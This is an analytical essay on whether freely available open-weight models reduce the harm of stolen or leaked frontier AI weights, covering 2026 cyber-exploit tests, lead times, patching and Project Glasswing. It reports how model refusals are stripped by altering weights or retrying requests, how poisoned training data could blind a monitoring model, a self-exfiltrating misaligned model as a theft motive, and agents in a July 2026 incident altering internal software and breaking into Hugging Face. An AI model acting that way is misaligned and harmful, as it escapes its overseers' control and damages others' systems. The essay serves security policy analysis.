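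Private tests, whose questions the developers have not seen, reduce this problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI ran its own private test and found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* reports a similar pattern across many benchmarks, with public tests understating the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, some of which serve a degraded version. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that open-weight models can look strong and still handle unfamiliar problems less well. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's result is consistent with his argument.

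Even a test of the dangerous task itself can mislead if it gives credit for partial success. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, on ExploitBench, where it scored 32%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. These scores understate the gap in the ability to take over a computer, because they include credit for early stages such as making the program crash. To take over a computer, an attacker has to get it to run code of his choosing. Kimi K3 did not manage this for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models managed it for 20 on average.

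In the same joint test, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 in The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, and completed the attack in one of ten runs. Two closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten runs. Ten runs give only a rough success rate, but it looks as if an attacker could make up for Kimi K3's lower rate on an unguarded network by trying more times. The exploit test looks more like a task Kimi K3 could not do.

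### The finds credited to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could build complete attacks as well as find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding a flaw is only the start. The attacker then has to turn it into something useful, such as the ability to read memory that should be off limits, and usually has to combine several such steps. An open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws therefore may not match it at exploiting them.

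Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws in outside security evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep. But it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview in CAISI's exploit-building test, so anyone judging it by discovery alone would have called it a substitute two months too early.

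By the end of September, the case for substitution was much stronger. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own test on the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On this task, a free model had caught up with the model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release less than six months earlier. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to raise alarm about a Chinese rival, but this result also implies that a theft of Mythos Preview would now matter less, which is an inconvenient conclusion for the company that has to guard it.

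Other tests suggest that smaller or cheaper models can do much of the work of building an exploit when someone has already found the flaw. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The public information and the fixes pointed the models to the flaws, so neither result shows that the models could have found them unaided.

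The free model GLM-5.3 can also discover flaws. In a session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's engine and chained them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000. These totals are poor evidence of relative skill, since they depend on how many people were looking and how much they spent. They also don't show whether GLM-5.3 would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview.

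An attacker can also use more than one free model. The security post *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro alone barely advanced the best open-weight results in simulated break-ins, but combining it with GLM-5.1 did advance them. Tests of one model at a time therefore understate the capability available without safeguards.

### The strongest model a developer holds

A thief takes whatever is on the developer's servers, which may be better than anything the developer sells. The free model should therefore be compared with the strongest model the thief could have reached, including any the developer has restricted or not yet released.

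In CAISI's July exploit test, the free model GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring generally available model, by about 19 points and Mythos Preview by about 36. Someone who compared GLM-5.2 only with products on sale would have missed nearly half of what a thief could gain by stealing Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the American models with filters and other outer safeguards switched off, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what stolen weights could do.

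Models that have not been released at all are harder to compare because outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind in its table of models but gives it no score. Published estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models also start from the closed model's release date. If a developer keeps a finished model for two months before releasing it, and an equal open-weight model appears four months after the release, a thief who copies the weights on the day the model is finished has them six months before anyone can download an equivalent. Open-weight developers also hold unreleased models, but these do not shorten the thief's advantage because an attacker could get them only through another theft.

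The same reasoning supports discounting some lapses, because old models quickly lose their value to a thief. In an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases, while Opus 4.6, released in February, never did. A criminal who stole the weights of Opus 4.6 in October 2026 to build exploits would probably have done better with GLM-5.3, which is free to download.

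The newest closed models remain well ahead. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack-building, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its own, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The scenarios differed between models, so the fractions are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide to attribute to that alone without evidence that GLM-5.3's set was much harder.

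### How long safeguards last in open-weight models

UK AISI notes that users who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. Its testers seldom needed to do this, because the models mostly complied with requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build exploits without any stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because the testers changed only their requests and not the model's weights.

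Anthropic researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, and the altered copy could still do most of its normal work, Kumari reports. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the unaltered model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison comes from a competitor that chose which attacks to try, but Irregular ran its 13 attack scenarios separately and GLM-5.3 refused none of them.

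Z.ai tried to limit the danger by reserving sensitive exploit features for approved security partners and adding safeguards against malicious requests, eWeek reports. But the approval scheme cannot restrict a copy of the model on somebody else's computer.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. This should last longer than a refusal, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even if someone removes its refusals. A user can still teach the model what is missing, as OpenAI's team acknowledged of gpt-oss. That takes data and expertise, so filtering probably stops more novices than specialists. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because a model needs mostly the same skills to attack a program as to repair one.

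For hacking, the leading open-weight models meet the condition about safeguards almost as well as stolen weights do. A closed rival with working safeguards does not meet it, however capable the model is. A closed rival whose safeguards fail meets it partly, because the attacker gets help but the company may notice and cut him off, as Anthropic did with the accounts it linked to biological weapons. Safeguards also affect which lapses count as serious. A person who sneaks into a restricted service but still faces its filters may get less use from it than from a free model with its refusals removed.

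### What it costs to run a substitute

Large open-weight models are free to download but need expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a top gaming graphics card holds. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2, compressed to one byte per weight, on rented data-centre chips.

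Few attackers need to buy such machines, because outside companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens in one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

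A low price can make up for a low success rate. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. A model with GLM-5.2's cost per attempt and Kimi K3's one-in-ten success rate would cost about $460 for each completed attack on The Last Ones. A model with Opus 4.6's cost per attempt and a 70% success rate would cost about $121. The weaker model costs nearly four times as much per success, but an organised gang could easily afford either.

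Renting is risky for criminals because the host can see the account and may keep records. Someone who wants complete privacy has to run the model on machines he controls, and if these are ordinary home computers, he has to use a weaker model. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. Someone who can rent a cluster can use models that are a few months behind.

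Stolen weights require the same kind of hardware as a freely available model, and a thief cannot safely hand them to a commercial host. The free model therefore tends to be cheaper to run, so cost is rarely a reason to think that a theft adds a great deal. Cost is mostly an obstacle for people who could not have run the stolen model either.

### Do blocked users switch?

All of this concerns what attackers could do. There is less evidence about whether they would move to another model after a developer shut them out.

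Developers' reports on misuse usually end when the account is banned. After Anthropic closes an account, it may never learn whether the user opened another one, downloaded an open-weight model or gave up. The reports do show that some people with harmful aims chose a closed model while free ones were available. They may have found the closed model better or just more convenient, but the convenience would disappear quickly once the developer blocked them.

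Some actors have gone to considerable trouble to get access to a particular closed model. MiniMax allegedly rushed to copy a new Claude model, which suggests that it did not consider the older version an adequate substitute. But MiniMax apparently wanted the outputs to train its own model, and the newest source is best for that purpose. A criminal who wants a working exploit may be much less particular.

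Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So an organisation under pressure found an open-weight model good enough for serious security work, even though CAISI rated stronger closed models well above it at the time. But Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing such models and could set one up faster than most people. The case shows that experts can switch models, but not how an amateur would manage.

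Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks attackers adapt faster than their victims, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. If so, criminals would readily switch to another model whenever it met their needs. That is plausible for gangs that already change their tools often, but it is a judgement about how such groups work, and no count of blocked users supports it yet.

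### Three attackers compared

Suppose someone steals a copy of the best American model's weights in October 2026. The obvious free alternative is GLM-5.3. The table applies the four conditions to three people who might want to use the stolen model to break into an organisation's computers.

| Condition | Lone novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal success | Doubtful, since he cannot finish what the model leaves undone | Close for flaws with a published fix, weaker for long attacks | Unlikely against well-defended targets |
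| Obtainable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No effective safeguards | Mostly, more so if others share altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable | Through a paid host, but not at home | Yes | Yes |

Novices have the most to gain from a better model. If GLM-5.3, which is free, gets halfway through an attack and stops, a professional can take over but a novice cannot, so it is a poor substitute for the stolen model when a novice attempts a hard task. However, novices are also the least likely to get hold of the stolen model. Unless the thief publishes the weights or sells access, they must still choose between GLM-5.3 and whatever a closed service will let them do.

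The argument for discounting the theft is strongest for the criminal group. Its members can direct a widely available model, correct its mistakes and choose easy victims. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, so a model that turns a published fix into an exploit for about $1,000 may be all the group needs. The stolen model would still help against better-defended companies, where the available model's record of 3 scenarios out of 13 is poor. But a group that can earn enough from easy targets may not think the theft worth the trouble.

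A state can easily meet every condition except equal success, so whether a freely available model can replace a stolen one depends on the gap in ability between them. A state is more likely than a gang to want one particular, well-guarded target, and it can't switch to an easier one. It also can't retry freely, because a failed attempt may reveal the operation. Skilled staff can make up for some of a weaker model's failings, and a state with strong models of its own would gain less from a theft. But RAND found several ways of stealing weights that only the most capable attackers could use, and most of those attackers work for states. The attackers best able to steal the strongest model are therefore often the ones for whom a freely available model is the poorest substitute.

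## What a lead of a few months is worth

A thief who copies a new model can use it at once, while everyone else waits for a free equivalent. People who discount security lapses argue that this wait is too short to matter. Lead time is the interval between one developer first having a capability and a substitute becoming widely available. For Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, it was a little under five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 to Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights in late August. It was longer for anyone who could have stolen the model before the announcement.

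Five months is ample time for an attack, but whether defenders can prepare for one in that time depends on how fast they work and whether they know what is coming.

### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leads arise and why they end. A developer turns money into computing and computing into performance, so that

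*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *i* is the money invested, *fₕ* gives the number of operations the money buys, and *fₐ* gives the performance a developer can get from those operations. Both functions rise over time because chips become cheaper and training methods improve. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys a better model each year, which benefits the biggest spenders too.

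The cost of a given capability can fall steeply. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the amount needed to reach that accuracy halved every nine months. If both rates held for language models, which is only an assumption, the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A rival with half the leader's budget would catch up in six or seven months, and one with a tenth of it in just under two years.

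Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with an imaginary "Capability X". The biggest spender reaches it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has moved on to something better. Events in 2026 fitted this pattern, with one lead ending as another, on a more dangerous capability, began. Days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the level for a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*).

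The simple version of this model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption because published weights and industrial espionage both let others skip the cost of training. A theft ends the developer's lead over the thief but not over anyone else. Pilz and colleagues think that whether society's defences succeed depends on the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious actors. If they are right, a theft takes away the time those defences need.

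### Time to adapt

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that governments would fail if they tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever. She says that the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, but once somebody has built a model with a particular capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, building another with the same capability gets cheaper every year. She thinks a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

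Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls were costly even though they could target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

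Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, which is why she values the present lag between private models and their open equivalents. They can also forecast the capability earlier. Defenders can then start preparing before the first model has it, so the buffer can be longer than the lead time.

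Toner's strategy depends on a delay before the capability spreads, so her expectation that it will spread anyway is a weak argument against strict security. If a model leaks on its first day, defenders have only the time they gained by forecasting the capability. She also warns that the delay may be too short even without a leak, if AI advances very quickly or the necessary changes prove too hard.

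*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes what defenders can do in the meantime. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Guarding weights acts on the second step, while adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the last three.

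| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Example for attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Agreements between countries to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Initial harm from that use | Defensive AI tools, shared warnings |
| Remedy | Wider effects of that harm | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans |

Bernardi and colleagues list leaks and theft among their reasons not to rely only on controls over the models. This is a good reason to build other defences, but most of them take time. A power company can't install a spare transformer on the day of an attack. If it would otherwise have time to prepare until a comparable model became widely available, a theft may bring the attack forward to a month when the transformer is still on order.

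### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a new model's hacking ability would let the public cause 10 serious incidents a month if it were available to everyone at once. Defenders start patching in month 0, and their work halves the monthly figure every two months. The number of incidents the public could cause in month *t* is then

*10 × 2^(−t/2)*

By month 6, when a substitute becomes public, the figure has fallen to 1.25. If nothing leaks before then, the incidents from month 6 onwards total about 4, compared with about 34 if the model had been public from month 0.

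Now suppose the model leaks and people misuse it in months 1 to 5. If the thieves are as active as the public would be, they add 7.1 incidents in month 1, then 5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.8, or about 20 in total. That is roughly five times as many as the substitute will cause. If the thieves are only a tenth as active, the leak adds about 2. The lower figure might fit a spy agency with a few chosen targets better than a gang that publishes the weights, although the agency's incidents could be more serious.

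Most of the added harm comes early, while most of the flaws are still open. A leak that allowed misuse only in months 4 and 5 would add about 4 incidents. If the substitute came out in month 4, which is closer to the gap most evaluators now measure, a leak exploited from month 1 would still add about 16 incidents.

The results depend heavily on how fast defenders patch. The share of incidents that a lead of *L* months prevents, compared with making the model public at once, is

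*1 − 2^(−L/h)*

where *h* is the number of months defenders take to halve the danger. The table also includes a case in which they waste the lead.

| How defenders patch | Total if public at month 0 | Total if public at month 6 | Share the lead prevents | Added by a fully exploited leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger halves every month | 20 | 0.3 | 98% | 10 |
| Danger halves every two months | 34 | 4 | 88% | 20 |
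| Danger halves every four months | 63 | 22 | 65% | 31 |
| Nobody patches until the model is public, then danger halves every two months | 34 | 34 | 0% | 50 |

If defenders do nothing until the public has the model, the lead merely postpones the same 34 incidents by six months, so a lead is valuable only if defenders use it. Slow patching makes a leak more harmful, however, because the thieves find more unpatched flaws.

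The argument for discounting the leak works in this example if defenders react only to attacks and the thieves' first attacks prompt them to start patching in month 1. The total is again about 34 incidents, but they happen five months earlier than they would have without the leak. If thieves a tenth as active as the public provoked the same reaction, the total would drop to about 9, because the early warning would prevent more incidents than the thieves caused. However, competent thieves try not to give defenders that warning.

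This example ignores that real attackers improve with practice and that new software brings new flaws, and its starting figure of 10 incidents a month is arbitrary. Doubling that figure would double every total in the table without changing the percentages. The percentages depend on the speed of patching, and some evidence about that speed emerged in 2026.

### How defenders used their lead in 2026

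Project Glasswing was Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic later put the number of initial participants at about 50 organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 reached that level in less than three months, at least on the Chrome exploit test.

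Organisations that owned their code did well at fixing flaws in it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The network security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

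Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, did much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 known patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details.

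Anthropic had anticipated this sort of doubt, saying that its reports were recent and that it expected many more patches soon. More did arrive by September, but then repairs almost stopped. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), total findings in the ledger rose from 26,153 in September to 37,966 in November, while fixes rose from 202 to 217.

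*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 5,276 findings in the public ledger that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of those after seven months. This is a fairer measure than dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, which gives 0.6%, because Anthropic had not yet checked or reported most of them. The true rate is probably higher than 4%. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger also omits the partners' own code, where repair was fastest.

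Even so, open-source software more closely resembles the wasted lead in the worked example than the successful one, because there are too few people to check reports and write fixes. By October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand, and it began sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. Poireault reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw.

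OpenAI opened its Daybreak programme to a wider group in May. The standard GPT-5.5 kept its usual safeguards. Verified defenders could get a version with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could get a more permissive one for simulated attacks. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on UK AISI's expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic had therefore lost its lead over its closest competitor within weeks. Criminals still had no full substitute for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's model kept its safeguards and account checks.

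A small case from the same month shows how little time can be enough. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The obvious explanation is that the patch had closed the hole several of them meant to use, though they may have had other reasons.

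OpenAI's totals are larger than Anthropic's but harder to interpret. Its Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases by June and automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of the findings were dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives a few cases that outsiders can check. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's national response team helped find six in MikroTik's router software. The makers have published fixes for all ten.

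A fix protects only the people who install it, and it reveals the flaw to everyone else. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand as saying that AI can turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes. He concludes that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days while the software's maker repairs it, as is customary, no longer protects anyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the average time from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. Poireault's magazine reported in October that, according to the financial analysts Moody's, exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If half the affected systems are still unpatched after three months, and half of those after another three, a quarter are still exposed at the end of a six-month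 lead.

There is some evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic implied. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This suggests that most of what Mythos Preview finds is of little use to criminals, and that the worked example's figure of 10 incidents a month may be far too high. But the catalogue lists disclosed flaws, and a thief with the model would prefer undisclosed ones. We also can't tell from the count what would have happened if criminals had had Mythos Preview in April.

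### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Some outsiders did have the model in April, or could at least use it. The private chat group's access, gained on the day of the announcement, is the closest thing to a real test of the worked example, so the evidence for it is worth examining.

The accounts in Fortune (2026), The Next Web and elsewhere all rely on Bloomberg, so having several of them adds little evidence. Bloomberg's evidence was fairly good. The Next Web reports that Bloomberg had a source and documents, and that the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. Anthropic's statement did not deny the access. It is reasonable to accept that the group used the model.

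How the group used the model is less certain. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributes the claim of regular but harmless use to documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who may have had reason to play the episode down. Anthropic could in principle check that claim against its records, since the model ran on systems that it or its contractor controlled.

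If the claim is true, the intruders had no wish to attack anyone, so the lapse added no incidents. In the worked example, they would count as thieves with an activity of zero. That doesn't mean the security was good. The lead over this group lasted less than a day, and Fortune reports that the members still had access when the story broke two weeks later. Someone with worse intentions could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws while hardly any had been patched, but would have lost the model once Anthropic shut them out.

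### Slower defences in biology

A software company can write a patch in days and send it to a billion devices, but developing a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it can take years. Detecting an outbreak also requires laboratories and staff. *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes the same contrast and says a sudden jump in biological capability is plausible within six to twelve months.

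A leading developer can use its model to find software flaws before attackers find them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model helps defenders as much in biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model might not lead to a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. They advise governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour the attacker and to prepare early to restrict them.

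Suppose it took five years of work on vaccines and monitoring to halve the danger from a biological capability. By the formula above, a six-month lead would prevent only about 7% of the harm, so defenders can't rely on a short lead to prepare. Five extra months of exposure after a theft would still be dangerous, because the thief would face almost no new defences during that time and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

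Forecasting helps more here. If defenders had started two years before the capability existed, the same six-month lead would give them two and a half years in total, enough to remove about 29% of the danger. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests had started to show that the ability was coming. Some of the measures she suggests are also much quicker than a vaccine. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can stockpile masks. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and offers these as a sketch.

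### The defenders left outside

Restricting a model to chosen defenders also keeps it from other defenders. Bernardi and colleagues call capability controls blunt instruments for this reason. Filtering out virology, for example, may hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand that would need access.

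Help for smaller defenders came late. In September, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support. OpenAI says local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers are among those who can register. A small water company could have asked for a scan under Daybreak from May, but it might not have had anyone to act on the results.

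A restricted release that leaks can do more harm than an open one, because attackers have the model while half the defenders are still waiting for it. Suppose that, in the worked example, half the vulnerable systems belong to insiders, who patch from month 0, and half to outsiders, who can't start until month 6. With no leak, there are about 19 incidents from month 6, compared with 4 in the original example and 34 if everyone gets the model at once. If the model leaks and thieves exploit it fully in months 1 to 5, they add about 35 incidents, most of them against outsiders, which brings the total to about 54. If the thieves are a tenth as active, the total is about 23 and the restriction is still worthwhile.

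Outsiders usually have some protection, because they receive the patches that insiders write. This is why Anthropic chose companies whose software many others depend on. For most of the 150 newcomers, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. At the launch, the independent developer Simon Willison judged that the software industry needed the time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

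Wider access would also have done little for maintainers who already had more reports than they could read. It would have been most useful to organisations that run their own software, which no outside company will repair, and have skilled staff to repair it. The others would probably have gained more in those five months from money and people to check findings and install fixes than from access to the model.

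## Harms that comparable models do not make redundant

Patches and a head start protect people from attackers who use a model as a tool, but security lapses can also cause other harms. An intruder in a developer's systems can read customers' files or corrupt the next model, and a developer's own agents can do damage with no intruder involved. These harms contradict the fourth premise of the argument for discounting lapses, which is that a lapse harms people only by giving others a model to use as a tool.

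### Why someone would steal weights

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists seven possible motives. He calls the post hastily written, but it is useful here because it includes motives he thinks are weak. The last column of the table applies this section's test to each motive.

| Motive | Banerjee's view | Effect of a free comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sell public access to the model | Unprofitable, since the thief lacks the developer's computing and scale | Makes it less profitable still |
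| Learn the developer's research methods | Weak, since weights reveal the network's design and little else | Small, since it holds someone else's methods |
| Remove the safeguards and misuse the model | A real motive, for example for weapons or mass surveillance | Large, if the free model is a true substitute |
| Sell the weights to another state | Might fetch over $100 million, but he doubts it | Lowers the price |
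| Get a model before its release | Fairly valuable if the model speeds up AI research | None until an equal model is public |
| Publish the weights out of principle | Very unlikely | Makes publication less harmful |
| The model copies itself out to escape control | Possible with a misaligned model | None |

Most of these motives weaken when a good model is free, so Banerjee's list supports much of the case for discounting theft. On resale, he says himself that stolen weights are not worth much more than free ones if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

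A rival developer that steals a model avoids the cost of training it. This mostly harms the victim, so people who discount security lapses can accept it without changing their view of the danger to everyone else. Stealing an unreleased model that speeds up research could have wider effects. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster. If a lagging country used it for four months before an equal model became freely available, it could do work that would have taken about 20 months at its old pace. It would keep most of that gain after the free model arrived.

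Research methods may also be worth more than the weights. Banerjee thinks a thief learns few of them from the weights alone, unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about the methods. But he thinks someone who got far enough into the developer's systems to copy the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. A rival who has them can build better models than any now available, which it could not have learned to do by downloading a comparable model.

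### Harm to people who rely on the model

A thief can use stolen weights to attack the people who use the original model. Someone with only a customer account must send each attempt to bypass the model's refusals to the developer, who may notice and close the account. Someone with the weights can make millions of attempts in private, then try the successful ones on the public version. An equally capable free model is a poor replacement for this purpose because, although a trick that works on one model sometimes works on another, the best way to find a model's weaknesses is to test that model directly.

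The theft matters more if companies have given the model access to their email, money or code, because anyone who can mislead the model can harm those companies. The developer's outer filters, which the thief does not have, may still stop some of these attacks. The developer can also retrain or replace the model, but only after learning of the theft.

Tampering, which Thiergart raised in her talk, may be easier than theft, which requires moving a very large file out of the building. A saboteur only has to get a small amount of corrupted data into the enormous amounts that developers bring in from outside to train their models. He could corrupt the training examples for a monitoring model so that it failed to flag a certain kind of misbehaviour. Customers would go on using the damaged model, and an equally good one elsewhere would not help them unless they knew to switch.

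According to OpenAI, its own agents replaced a trusted piece of software in the company's internal store with an altered copy during the July 2026 incident. Other test machines might then have run the copy, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, which distributes many of the open-weight models that people would use as substitutes. If they had altered a popular model there, they would have compromised one of those substitutes. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and said that its published software was clean.

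The clearest exception is the theft of customers' data. If a hospital sends patients' records to a closed model and someone steals them, the patients lose their privacy even if comparable models are widely available.

### When strong security is worth its cost

These harms are reasons for security, but they do not justify every measure. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage takes the drawbacks of security measures seriously. He wrote the essay in early 2025 to answer people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from a determined state, or that trying would slow research too much.

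Brundage concedes that strong security is hard to achieve and has drawbacks. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and a state may spend more on breaking in than a company can spend on keeping it out. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Limiting access to the weights also reduces the number of employees who can help improve the model. Most leading developers were only a few months ahead of their closest competitor, and he thinks none could accept a measure that halved its speed. Requiring security clearances for all employees would exclude the many foreign researchers whom American companies need. Strict limits would also slow safety research, much of which involves testing the newest models.

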